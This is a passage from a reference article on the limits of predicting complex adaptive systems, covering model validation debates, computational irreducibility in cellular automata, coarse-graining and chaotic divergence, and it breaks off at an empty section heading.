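# Limits of prediction for complex adaptive systems: when a model cannot stand in for the system

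## Using a model to stand in for a system

A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to each other and to their surroundings. Economies, ecosystems, immune systems and cities are the usual examples. People who must make decisions about such systems can seldom experiment on them, because nobody can rerun an economy or undo a change in climate after testing it. So they build or find a model, watch what it does, and expect the system to do the same. Epidemiologists, economists, climate scientists and traffic planners all work this way. Researchers who study the limits of prediction try to determine when that expectation fails, and what one can still predict when it does.

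### Systems, models and stand-ins

The *target system* is the real system that someone wants to predict. Gross and Strand (2000), in *Can Agent-Based Models Assist Decisions on Large-Scale Practical Problems?*, define a *model* as a formal, theoretical or physical system intended to resemble the target in specified respects. Most models are *simpler surrogates*, which have fewer parts or simpler rules than the target. Transims, a computer model of road traffic in Albuquerque, New Mexico, is one example. It follows individual cars, but on a scaled-down road network and with drivers who obey a limited set of rules. A *same-class model* is the same kind of system as the target and has similar complexity. It might be a second city that has already built the bridge the first is considering, a second population of the same species, or another trained neural network.

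John Holland's *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (2006) describes complex adaptive systems as large collections of components, often called agents, that interact and adapt or learn. He lists four shared features, all of which city traffic has. The agents act in parallel, as when thousands of drivers signal to each other at once with brake lights, indicators and their position on the road. Their actions are conditional, of the form "if this signal is present, do that". Their rules come in modules, such as routines for merging or overtaking, which a driver can combine at an unfamiliar junction. The agents also change over time, mostly in ways that improve their performance.

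*Adaptation* is change that improves performance, as opposed to random variation, and *learning* is adaptation that an agent draws from its own experience. Holland breaks adaptation into two problems, credit assignment and rule discovery. In credit assignment, the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions contributed to a much later result. A commuter who arrives late, for example, may have been delayed by the departure time, the choice of bridge or the lane. In rule discovery, the agent has to replace rules that failed. Random new rules will hardly ever work, so it recombines pieces of rules that have worked. Because drivers adapt, a model of how they drive today may not predict how they will drive next year.

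*Emergence* is the appearance, in a whole, of properties that its parts do not have separately. A traffic jam is a simple example, because a single car cannot be a jam. Holland doubts that the field needs a sharper definition, and notes that biology has advanced without an agreed definition of "life" or "species". *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes emergent properties as ones that nobody can deduce by analysing the individual parts, but the paper's own traffic examples can be explained. Phantom jams, which form and dissolve without accidents or roadworks, come from waves of stopping and starting. Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows traffic throughout the network, comes from how drivers' choices interact with the road layout, and planners who understand it can find the road responsible and close it. Emergence alone therefore does not prevent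 prediction, but the modeller has to study the interactions as well as the parts.

### The model-as-proxy assumption

Anyone who reads a model's behaviour as the target system's behaviour relies on the *model-as-proxy assumption*. (The label is this reference's own, not an established term.) The assumption is safe under three conditions:

1. Completeness: the model contains everything that affects the outcome.
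2. Small error: the model's errors stay small or average out.
3. Stability: the system keeps behaving the same way once people use the model.

A planner who tests a new pattern of traffic lights on a computer needs all of these conditions to hold. If the model has no cyclists, and cyclists block the turning lane, the planner will get the queues wrong. A slight mistake about how hard drivers brake may average out over ten thousand cars, or it may determine whether a jam forms. If the city publishes its forecast, drivers may read it and take another route. No model fully meets the completeness condition. In practice people accept a weaker version, that whatever the model leaves out makes no difference to the question being asked.

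A model can also become accurate by influencing what it represents. Gross and Strand discuss an anecdote about Picasso, who heard that Gertrude Stein did not resemble his portrait of her and replied that she eventually would. If she did, Picasso may have seen something essential in her, she may have grown to resemble a famous picture, or the picture may have changed how people saw her. Only in the first case would Picasso have made a prediction in the ordinary sense.

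### What there is to predict, and how well

A model may predict some things about a system better than others. An *exact course of events* is a full history, down to details such as when a particular car reaches a junction and how long it waits there. A *probability distribution* assigns chances to outcomes, as a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain does. A *qualitative pattern* is a regular kind of behaviour, such as stop-and-go waves on crowded roads, described without saying when or where each one will occur. A *bound* rules out some outcomes, such as a drive across town taking less than ten minutes. Someone who cannot predict the exact course may still be able to predict the other three. *How Computational Models Predict the Behavior of Complex Systems* (Symons and Boschetti, 2012) gives the example of roulette, where nobody can predict a single round but the long-run results are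 so regular that casinos treat a departure from them as a sign of possible cheating.

A forecast can fall short because the system allows no better, or because forecasters do not yet have a good enough model. Beckage, Gross and Kauffman (2011), in *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*, accordingly separate *intrinsic predictability*, which belongs to the system, from *realised predictability*, which forecasters achieve with the models and parameter values they have. *Enhancing Predictability Assessment*, an overview of ways to measure both, puts the distinction in symbols. Realised predictability is a function ρ(*m*, *S*) of the forecasting model *m* and the system *S*. Intrinsic predictability, ρ(*S*), depends on the system alone. It is hard to calculate even for simple kinds of data, so the overview estimates it by the best value that any model could reach:

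ρ(*S*) ≈ sup ρ(*m*, *S*), taken over all models *m*

where "sup" stands for the upper limit of the values. Nobody can try every model. In practice the best score so far gives a floor: the system is at least this predictable, and perhaps more.

A researcher cannot tell from a single model's error whether the system is hard to predict or the model suits it badly, as Pennekamp, Iles and colleagues point out in *The intrinsic predictability of ecological time series* (2019). An estimate of the limit on prediction would help researchers decide where to direct their effort. Xu and colleagues reason that further work on the best algorithms should be worthwhile if they fall far below the limit, but wasted if they have nearly reached it, even where accuracy is low. The same reasoning applies to how far ahead to forecast. If farmers need weather forecasts with 80 per cent accuracy, and forecasts keep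 to that standard for ten days on average, money spent on monthly forecasts would do nothing for the farmers.

Beckage and colleagues argue that the nature of living systems places strong intrinsic limits on prediction in ecology. Even high intrinsic predictability does not guarantee a usable forecast. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* states that a fully deterministic system has perfect intrinsic predictability, given perfect knowledge of its starting state and parameters, but that it may be computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can find its outcome with substantially less computation than its own steps require.

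### Silicon surrogates and the problem of validation

In *Would-Be Worlds* (1997), the mathematician John Casti made one of the boldest claims for models as stand-ins. He wrote that cheap computing had, for the first time, allowed scientists to do genuine laboratory experiments on complex systems, using "silicon surrogates" for real social, biological and physical processes. He was thinking mainly of agent-based models, programs in which many simulated individuals follow rules and their interaction produces the large-scale behaviour. His enthusiasm had some basis. The physicist Per Bak's sandpile model has very simple rules, yet it reproduces statistical features that researchers have attributed to earthquakes, forest fires and biological evolution. Holland, who also advocated computer models, claimed less for them. He compared exploratory models to thought experiments, which "define possibilities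 not actualities".

Gross and Strand test Casti's claim against what they call postnormal problems, which are urgent and have high stakes and uncertainties that may be irreducible. Unlike a wrong model of an ant colony, which does little harm, a wrong climate model may lead to irreversible losses, so its users need grounds for trusting it before they act. Gross and Strand look for such grounds in three places.

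The obvious way to test a model is to compare its predictions with what then happens. After repeated success, it is rational to trust the model under similar conditions, though it could still be wrong. But there is only one climate, it responds slowly, and it is too valuable to experiment on. The test result would come too late to inform the decision, and by then the damage may be permanent.

Modellers can instead check whether the model reproduces the past, which is called retrodiction. However, a huge number of models, both simple and elaborate, will match the same record within its margin of error, and their predictions can differ. Modellers can choose among them by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest, but that choice is rational only if the record already contains whatever will determine what happens next. This is plausible for ant colonies, but much less so where the record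 is short and patchy, where feedbacks make small changes matter, and where people have recently begun to push the system into new conditions. Gross and Strand found all three conditions in the climate. Before the end of the eighteenth century, for example, observations covered only about 3 per cent of the earth's surface. If the Gulf Stream disappeared from northern Europe, the climate would move outside the range of the record.

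A model might also deserve trust because of structural similarity, meaning that its parts and mechanisms match what scientists know about the system. Gross and Strand think this is unrealistic for systems with so many different parts, places and causes, and they compare the attempt to climbing a higher tree to reach the moon. They give little weight to agreement among many models, since the models may share faulty input data or an unnoticed design feature.

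Traffic in Albuquerque avoids most of these difficulties because it changes quickly, is easy to observe, and planners can test a model against it almost every day. For a new road, they have to wait longer to check the prediction, and its success depends on whether drivers keep following the same rules. An ordinary traffic model can't be relied on during a riot, because it assumes ordinary behaviour.

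This is a philosophical argument, not a survey of how models have performed, and it is strongest against a model with only one kind of support. Gross and Strand grant that combining all the checks would be ideal, but then reject each check separately. A model that reproduces the record, rests on well-tested physics and passes frequent short-term tests is better supported than it would be by any one of these alone. The argument remains strong for kinds of change that nobody has yet observed, because every check then relies on extrapolation and all the extrapolations may be wrong together.

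For such cases Gross and Strand would keep unvalidated models as aids to learning, to find new scenarios and work out what one's assumptions imply. They want these models to have a rich internal structure, because if the programmers have left out, for example, the effect of melting polar ice on ocean currents, nobody will discover that effect by running the program.

### The complexity paradox

The more processes and parameters modellers add for the sake of realism, the harder it becomes to know whether a test of the model means anything. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes calls this the complexity paradox in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*. Each new parameter needs a measured value, a mathematical form and an assumption about how it interacts with the rest, so when the model fits the data, or fails to, it is hard to tell which of these is responsible. Oreskes cites a 1973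 analysis by O'Neill of models that track radioactive substances through ecosystems. As the number of variables rose, the bias due to any one of them fell, but the measurement errors accumulated and the prediction became more uncertain. Making a model more complete can therefore increase its error, while the added realism makes people trust it more.

Calibration can hide the fact that a model has the causes wrong. Modellers often adjust parameters until the model reproduces the observations, and if nothing limits the adjustments, the model can be made to fit any observations. Astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy kept the earth at the centre of the universe by adding epicycles, circles that ride on other circles, and their predictions remained more accurate than those of the Copernican system until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits. Such a model is good enough for predicting where Mars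 will be next month. The danger arises when a modeller takes the good fit as proof that the model has the causes right and relies on it in untested conditions.

Oreskes finds that accurate predictions are mostly about systems with few measurable variables or about repeated events, where forecasters can learn from their mistakes. The US National Weather Service, for example, issues ten million forecasts a year. Forecasters cannot learn this way from a prediction for ten thousand years ahead, such as the one for radioactive leakage from the planned waste store at Yucca Mountain. Oreskes also considers all models open, meaning that something they omit or misdescribe may turn out to matter. (Radical openness is the stronger claim that exchange between a system and its surroundings changes both and does not reduce to fixed inputs and outputs.) She recommends that scientists use short-term predictions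 to test models and offer policymakers "what if" scenarios instead of long-range forecasts.

Her warning example is the Red River flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in spring 1997. The Weather Service had forecast a crest of 47.5 feet without further precipitation and 49 feet with it. Residents added a margin and prepared for 51 feet. The river crested at 54.11 feet and caused between $1 billion and $2 billion of damage. The forecasters had attached verbal disclaimers, but local officials treated the figures as facts, and in some cases as the maximum.

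### The defence of prediction

Boschetti, Fulton and colleagues, in *What is a model, why people don’t trust them*, reply that critics of this kind misunderstand prediction and wrongly treat it as optional. Boschetti and colleagues use the word to mean an estimate of the likely limits of behaviour, not a prophecy of an exact event. Weather forecasts are unreliable beyond five or six days, yet people travelling to Darwin, in tropical Australia, in January know they needn't pack for −40 °C.

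Symons and Boschetti develop this into an account of predictive power, using the logician Jaakko Hintikka's idea that to know something is to be able to rule out the possibilities in which it is false. A model has predictive power to the extent that it lets people rule out possible futures or give them less weight. Without predictive power, a decision-maker would have to treat all the outcomes she had thought of as equally likely, and would give the others no chance. Choosing a plan means expecting it to turn out better than its rivals, so every non-arbitrary decision involves prediction. The useful question is then whether a model predicts better than the alternative, which is often expert judgement. The evidence on this was thin when Boschetti and Symons wrote *Why the outputs of models should be interpreted as predictions*. They knew of one comparative study, in which statistical methods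 outperformed experts on average.

On this definition, the critics' own proposals contain predictions. A scenario of the kind Oreskes recommends is a conditional prediction about what will happen if the town takes a certain action. Symons and Boschetti argue that learning from models also requires predictive success, because there is no reason to think that a pilot who trains on an inaccurate flight simulator will learn to handle a real plane. The analogy is persuasive for training but fits thought experiments less well, since one can find out what an assumption implies even if it is false.

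Symons and Boschetti also object to trusting a model's account of the past while distrusting its forecasts. A deterministic model run forward from present data gives a single prediction. Reconstructing the past requires a search for earlier states that the model would carry forward to the present data. Several different states may fit, and the search may take too much computing to finish. The faults that affect the forecast also affect the reconstruction, and the search adds errors of its own. Symons and Boschetti conclude that, without further information, a model deserves more trust about the future than about the past. Their argument assumes that the model already represents the process well, which they admit would look question-begging to a thorough sceptic. It also relies on the ambiguity that many histories fit the same data, which is close to the one Gross and Strand raised against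 retrodiction.

Some of this dispute arises because Oreskes chiefly criticizes long-range deterministic forecasts, which Boschetti and Symons do not defend. The remaining disagreement is about bounds. The bound on Darwin's temperature is safe because people have lived through many Januaries there and expect the next to be similar, and Boschetti and colleagues acknowledge that it would need revision if the tropical climate changed. At Grand Forks, some people treated 49 feet as an upper bound, and the river rose five feet above it. In a one-off problem, people often want to use the model to find out whether the old bounds still hold.

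## Simpler models: why some processes allow no shortcut

People use a simpler model of a system because it should let them get an answer with less work than simulating every step. An astronomer with a formula for the earth's orbit can calculate the planet's position a thousand years ahead without working through every day in between. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes, which he called *computationally irreducible*, allow no such shortcut. This obstacle would remain even if the modeller knew all the rules, measured the starting state exactly and left nothing out.

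### Two rules and one black cell

Wolfram worked with cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change colour in steps according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the *elementary* automata, the cells form a single row and are either black or white. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns an outcome to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by reading its eight outcomes as a binary number, with 1 for black and the patterns in order from 111 down to 000. For example, the outcomes 00011110 give Rule 30.

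Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Under Rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's colour if it and its right neighbour are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. From a single black cell on a white row, the two rules produce these patterns:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 |
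| 2 | 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Each black cell passes its influence one place to the left and one to the right, and two influences that meet in the same cell cancel. The colour of a cell after *t* steps therefore depends on how many routes lead to it from the original black cell, where a route is a series of *t* moves to the left or right. If reaching the cell takes *k* moves to the right, the number of routes is the binomial coefficient

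C(*t*, *k*) = *t*! / (*k*! (*t* − *k*)!)

The cell is black if this number is odd, and white if it is even or if no route reaches the cell. At step 4 the coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, so only the two outermost cells are black.

Finding a cell's colour doesn't require calculating the coefficient. A nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas implies that C(*t*, *k*) is odd exactly when, in binary, *k* has a 1 only in places where *t* also has a 1. This holds for *t* = 6 (110) and *k* = 2 (010), and C(6, 2) = 15 is odd. It fails for *k* = 1 (001), and C(6, 1) = 6 is even. One million has twenty binary digits, so twenty comparisons give the colour of any cell in the millionth row, whereas running every step would take about a trillion cell updates.

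Rule 30 lacks this structure because influences don't simply add up or cancel. If a cell is already black, for example, its right-hand neighbour makes no difference to its next colour. The pattern has some order, including regular stripes along its left edge, but the middle column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on) looks random, and mathematicians know of no counterpart to the binomial formula. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether computing the *n*th cell of that column takes effort at least proportional to *n*.

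### Proofs about classes, conjectures about cases

*Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) treats physical processes as computations that transform initial data according to physical laws. Simulating every step always shows what such a process does, and Wolfram suggested that for many physical systems there is no better way. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he calls such irreducibility "a very general phenomenon" and suspects that it occurs in human thought.

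His evidence was largely experimental. He watched automata run and sorted them into four classes: those that settle into a steady state, those that end in periodic or nested patterns, those that look random, and those in which localised structures move about and interact. He then conjectured that most automata in the last two classes are irreducible. But an automaton can look random and still have a shortcut. Rule 90 looks random if it starts from a random row, but one can compute a later row without running the steps in between by combining the patterns that each black cell would have produced alone.

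Some related claims have been proved. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that used it to predict whether the second program itself would stop, then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Mathematicians call problems like this one, the halting problem, *undecidable*. Some automata can emulate any computer, and for these the equivalent problem is whether a starting row will ever lead to a blank one. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to have been proved undecidable when they surveyed the rules in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

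In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990), Cristopher Moore showed that a particle moving in a three-dimensional force field can be equivalent to a general-purpose computer. Almost every question about such a particle's long-term motion is undecidable, even for someone who knows its starting state exactly. The construction requires the particle's position to have unlimited precision, so it would not work with much noise.

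Undecidable questions ask whether something will *ever* happen. An automaton's state at step one million is always decidable, because anyone can run it that far. Israeli and Goldenfeld use "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably, for lack of a better definition, but a forecaster with a deadline needs to distinguish them. A system with a finite number of states must eventually repeat itself, so a long enough run can in principle settle whether something will ever happen in it, though that run may be far too long to be useful.

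The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, comes closer to Wolfram's claim because it is about how long computations take. It compares two time limits, *f*(*n*) and *g*(*n*), for problems of size *n*. If *f*(*n*) log *f*(*n*) / *g*(*n*) tends to zero as *n* grows, some problem can be solved within the larger limit *g*, up to a constant factor, but not within *f*. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about *n*³ steps but not in *n*². So no general method can speed up every computation by a large factor.

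These proofs all show that a class of problems contains hard cases. Since Rule 110 can emulate any computer, some of its starting rows must be hard to predict, though the typical row might not be. Rule 30 started from one black cell produces a single sequence, and none of the theorems shows how hard that sequence is to predict. Nobody has written down rules for an ecosystem or an economy that a proof could apply to.

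### Weak emergence and the size of a model

The philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the small-scale rules and the external conditions, but only by simulation. One of his examples is John Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton in which a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. The R-pentomino, a figure of five live cells, grows into a sprawling population that stabilises after 1,103 steps, a number people learned by running the game. The glider also has five cells, but it reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so one can calculate its position after a million steps if nothing gets in its way. A state that seems weakly emergent may therefore lose that status when somebody finds a pattern.

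*Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (Schmickl, 2022) looked for a large-scale regularity in the same game. Schmickl ran the game 3,030 times on a 201 by 201 grid, for 5,000 steps each, and varied the share of cells alive at the start from 0 to 100 per cent. From most starts between about 7 and 70 per cent, the live population ended near 2.9 per cent of the grid. His models failed when he tried to derive this result from the rules without simulating. Simple models from population biology did predict it after he had fitted their constants, such as growth rate and carrying capacity, to the simulation results.

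Schmickl interprets the failure as a sign of *strong* emergence, meaning that no consistent model could derive the property from the small-scale rules. That goes too far, because the failure of two kinds of model does not rule out a third, and Bedau counts the simulation itself as a derivation. But Schmickl's result shows that a model with a few constants can stand in for 40,401 interacting cells if the question is only about density and someone has already simulated the cells.

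The philosopher Paul Cilliers argued in *Complexity and Postmodernism* (1998) that a proper model of a complex system must be as complex as the system itself. Small causes can have large effects in such systems, so the modeller cannot be sure in advance that what the model omits is unimportant.

Irreducibility gives this claim only weak support, because irreducibility limits how quickly one can reach the answer, while Cilliers's claim concerns how much the model must contain. Rule 30 fits on one line, and a program of a few lines will eventually print its millionth row, which has two million cells. Moreover, a model needs the full complexity of its target only if "proper" means that it reproduces every detail, and Schmickl's population models reproduce none of them. Cilliers is right that modellers cannot be certain which omissions matter, which is close to Oreskes's point that all models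 are open. Birhane (2021) similarly argues in *Automating Ambiguity* that predicting the complex behaviour of people and societies with precision is impossible in principle. A forecast of an average or a range can still be useful without that precision.

### Must ecologists wait for the ecosystem?

The strong intrinsic limits that Beckage and colleagues see in ecology rest mainly on irreducibility. They illustrate the idea with a three-colour automaton from Wolfram's book. A run from a single grey cell seems to reach a stable state only near the end of 9,000 steps, and they doubt that anyone could have predicted this without running it. They expect ecosystems to behave in the same way, for three reasons:

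- Ecologists cannot state in advance which features of the environment will matter to a species, especially in conditions that it has not met before. The relevant features may also change with the competitors and predators around it.
- Each added species can interact with many others. Effects spread through the network, and an interaction can change in strength or even in sign as species come and go.
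- Living things create new niches. The first trees made room for spring flowers on the forest floor, plants that grow on other plants, and animals that live in the canopy. Beckage and colleagues call the possibilities that lie one step beyond the present ones the "adjacent possible". They compare predicting them to foreseeing, a century ago, the value of an internet search company.

They conclude that ecologists will know how ecosystems respond to climate change only after the response has happened. Similarly, watching an introduced species in a particular community may be the only way to find out whether it will become invasive there. In their view, an irreducible system has to evolve "on its own characteristic time scale".

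This last claim is stronger than irreducibility justifies. Irreducibility sets a minimum number of computational steps, but it does not fix how long each step takes. If people know the rules and the starting state, a faster machine may run the same steps and finish before the system does. Beckage and colleagues relied on fast machines when they ran their automaton 100,000 times from random starts, for 100 steps each, and found that the row totals followed a regular distribution. Weather services also compute the atmosphere step by step, on a coarse grid, and their forecasts are useful because the computer simulates a day in much less than a day.

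A faster computer would still not be enough to predict an ecosystem, because nobody knows the ecosystem's full rules or state. The ecosystem may also carry out more operations at once than any computer could. But the arguments about niches concern missing knowledge, and they would apply even if the computation were easy. The argument about interactions is closer to irreducibility, though having many interacting parts does not prove that a system is irreducible. The review *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office. Each of its roughly 10²⁵ molecules follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the temperature of the room is still predictable.

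Fieldwork can supply missing knowledge, such as how a new species competes with resident species, but it cannot provide a shortcut for predicting an irreducible process. Pennekamp and colleagues (2017) report that ecologists disagree about how much prediction is possible, and that some have made accurate and reliable forecasts with models of the underlying mechanisms. They write that sceptics count uncertainty about models and parameters among the causes of irreducibility, although research can often reduce this uncertainty.

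Beckage and colleagues accept that some averages are predictable. Ecologists may be able to forecast roughly which species will make up a forest even if they cannot say which tree will fill a particular gap. However, Beckage and colleagues think most ecosystems have too few individuals, and depend too much on local encounters, for averaging to work as well as it does in a gas.

### Coarse-graining: predicting less but more easily

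Wolfram's argument assumes that the forecaster wants every detail. This is the starting point of Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), who reply that physicists usually want only large-scale information. *Coarse-graining* replaces detailed states by averages or groups. Israeli and Goldenfeld wanted to know whether groups of cells in a complicated automaton might follow a simple rule of their own. They searched for such rules as follows:

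1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells.
2. Run the original rule, *A*, for *N* steps on every possible set of three adjacent blocks, and record what the middle block becomes.
3. Choose a projection, *P*, which gives each possible block a label. Some different blocks must share a label, and this is where information is lost.
4. Check whether the labels alone determine the outcome. Whenever two sets of three blocks have the same labels, the middle blocks that they produce must also have the same label. If so, the labels follow a rule of their own, *B*. If not, try another projection or block size.

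A successful coarse-graining satisfies, for every starting row *a* and every number of steps *t*,

*P*(*A*^(*N·t*)(*a*)) = *B*^*t*(*P*(*a*))

where the powers indicate how many times each rule is applied. Running the detailed automaton for *N·t* steps and then labelling the blocks must give exactly the same result as labelling them at the start and running the coarse automaton for *t* steps.

Rule 146, for example, produces behaviour that looks random. Under this rule, a cell turns black only from the patterns 001, 100 and 111. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and labelled a block black only if all its cells were black. The labels then follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black a step earlier. Working backwards confirms this. Under Rule 146, three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells a step earlier,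 which require seven the step before and nine the step before that. After three steps, a block can therefore be solid black only if it and both neighbouring blocks were solid black at the start.

The coarse model makes no errors, but it describes only how solid black regions shrink. In a random row with equal numbers of black and white cells, one block in eight is solid black. After one coarse step the proportion falls to 1 in 512, and after two to 1 in 32,768. By then the coarse picture is almost entirely white, but the detailed automaton is still producing complicated patterns.

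A simplified version of Rule 184, a crude model of one-lane traffic, keeps more of the information people would want. In Rule 184, each black cell is a car, which moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and labelled each pair by whether it held two cars, one or none. These labels also follow a rule of their own. The full pairs show traffic jams, the empty pairs show open road, and the half-full pairs show mostly free-flowing traffic. The simplified version loses the exact position of a car within its pair, which few planners would need.

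Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of lost information. *Irrelevant* detail does not affect long-term behaviour, because its effects die out after a few steps. *Relevant* detail does affect the later history, often without limit in space or time, but the chosen labels never reflect the difference. When they changed a small part of a Rule 146 row without changing its labels, the effects spread through the detailed pattern, but the coarse pattern stayed the same. A complicated rule can become a simple one only by losing relevant detail, so the coarse model cannot account for every possible history of the original.

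They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including some from each of Wolfram's four classes, and this never turned a simple rule into a complicated one. They could not coarse-grain the other 16, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right or black and white swapped. They suspected that they failed for lack of computing power, since even with only two labels there are 2^(2^*N*) − 2 projections to try.

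Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, shortened the search by abandoning a labelling as soon as part of it breaks the condition. On a laptop, they checked all pairs of elementary rules for blocks of up to seven cells, where an exhaustive search would have had to check about 3.4 × 10³⁸ labellings. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, none of which needed blocks of seven. They still found none for the 16 rules, and they leave open whether those rules can be coarse-grained at all. The reply to Wolfram therefore does not yet cover Rule 30, his best-known example.

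The coarse-graining result for Rule 110, which has been proved undecidable, is weaker than it sounds. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained Rule 110 to Rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. This worked because Rule 110 never produces the five-cell pattern 01010, so the pattern can occur only in the starting row. They labelled that pattern black and all others white, and the coarse model correctly predicts that the black label will disappear, a prediction they themselves call trivial. Later accounts, such as *Prediction* and *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), omit that qualification and present Rule 110 as a complex automaton that becomes simple and predictable.

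Israeli and Goldenfeld also reduced a 14-colour automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, which can emulate every other automaton, to a four-colour one in which nothing changes. The four-colour automaton correctly shows three kinds of persistent structure in the original. For this reduction, they had to fill in parts of the rule that Albert and Culik had left open.

They were surprised to find so many coarse-grainings. Using blocks of two cells and two labels, they found one for about a third of the elementary rules, compared with roughly one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour automata. They explain this using *Kolmogorov complexity*, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that generates it. The full rule table for blocks of two takes 128 bits, but the 8 bits of the original rule are enough to generate it. As the blocks grow, the table gets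 longer while the information in it stays the same, so it must contain more regularities.

Based on this argument and numerical experiments, Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost all automata have a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. Even if they are right, the coarse model may be as uninformative as Rule 0. A forecaster needs a coarse model whose labels match something people want to know, and the system may not have one.

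### Evolution without an end

Beckage and colleagues are unsure how far coarse-graining can help in biology, because living things keep creating possibilities that earlier groupings did not include. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil study this kind of growth mathematically in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016). They prove that a system must be undecidable if its adapted states keep becoming more complex in a precise sense they call strong open-ended evolution.

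The theorem assumes that the population and its environment form a computable system, so that an algorithm can calculate each state from the one before. It also assumes that the measures of complexity give low values to random objects as well as to simple ones, because otherwise noise would count as progress. Growth in complexity must also be stable, without repeated large losses. The proof covers three such measures of complexity, and Hernández-Orozco and colleagues only conjecture that similar limits hold for others.

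The reasoning is roughly as follows. Suppose an algorithm could work out when the system will reach each of its adapted states. A short program could then produce the thousandth adapted state, or the millionth, from the rules, the starting conditions and the state's number in the sequence. But states that such a short program can produce cannot keep gaining the kind of complexity that the definition requires. Finding the adapted states of an open-ended system must therefore involve questions that no algorithm can answer in every case.

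The converse does not hold, because an undecidable system need not evolve at all. No one has shown that life on earth meets the definition, which requires complexity to grow without limit. The earth has finite resources and a finite future. The result supports the intuition behind the adjacent possible, that an algorithm able to foresee every innovation would leave no room for endless innovation. It does not limit forecasts for a fixed date, such as how much of a forest will be oak in fifty years.

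## Models of the same kind: why near copies diverge

A forecaster who distrusts simplified models may look for one as complex as the target system. For example, a weather forecaster might find a past day whose maps look almost like today's and expect tomorrow to resemble the day that followed it. The atmosphere on that past day had every cloud and eddy that a computer model leaves out. But it was not quite the same as today's, and in many systems small differences grow until a near copy is no better a guide than a random past state of the system. Copies can differ in their starting state or in their rules, and chance events can separate them even if they start alike.

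### How long a small error stays small

Suppose that two copies of a system follow the same rules from starting states that differ by a small amount *δ*. In a chaotic system, the gap grows exponentially on average for as long as it is small. After a time *t* it is roughly

*δ* · e^(*λt*)

The *Lyapunov exponent*, *λ*, is the average rate at which small errors grow, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of up to *Δ*, the forecast remains useful until the gap reaches that size. Setting *δ* · e^(*λT*) equal to *Δ* and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

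*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*)

Because *δ* appears inside a logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same fixed amount of time.

The logistic map, a simple model of a population that reproduces in generations, shows how quickly near copies can diverge. If *x* is the population as a share of the largest possible one, the next generation is *r*·*x*(1 − *x*), where *r* sets the growth rate. With *r* = 4, one step multiplies a small error in *x* by 4 − 8*x*. The size of this factor is 0 when *x* is one half and nearly 4 when *x* is close to 0 or 1. The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of that size. Here it is ln 2, so small errors double per step on average.

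A change of variable shows where the doubling comes from. If *x* = sin²(π*θ*), one step of the map doubles *θ*, and only the fractional part of the result matters. In binary, doubling moves the digits one place to the left, so each step drops the first digit of the fraction. Someone who knows twenty binary digits of the starting *θ* can therefore predict about twenty steps. The state at any later generation *t* is *x* = sin²(2^*t*·π*θ*), so the map is chaotic but not computationally irreducible. This formula cannot predict far ahead in practice because nobody can measure the starting state precisely enough.

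An error of one millionth grows to about 0.1 in 17 steps, since the base-2 logarithm of 100,000 is 16.6. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about 10 steps. Two runs that start one millionth apart behave much as the formula predicts:

| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 17 | 0.973 | 0.999 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 |
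| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

The gap reaches 0.1 one step later than expected because the growth factor varies from step to step. By step 20, neither run helps predict the other. Their long-run statistics still agree. From almost any starting value, the population spends about a fifth of its time above 0.9.

### When better measurement buys less and less time

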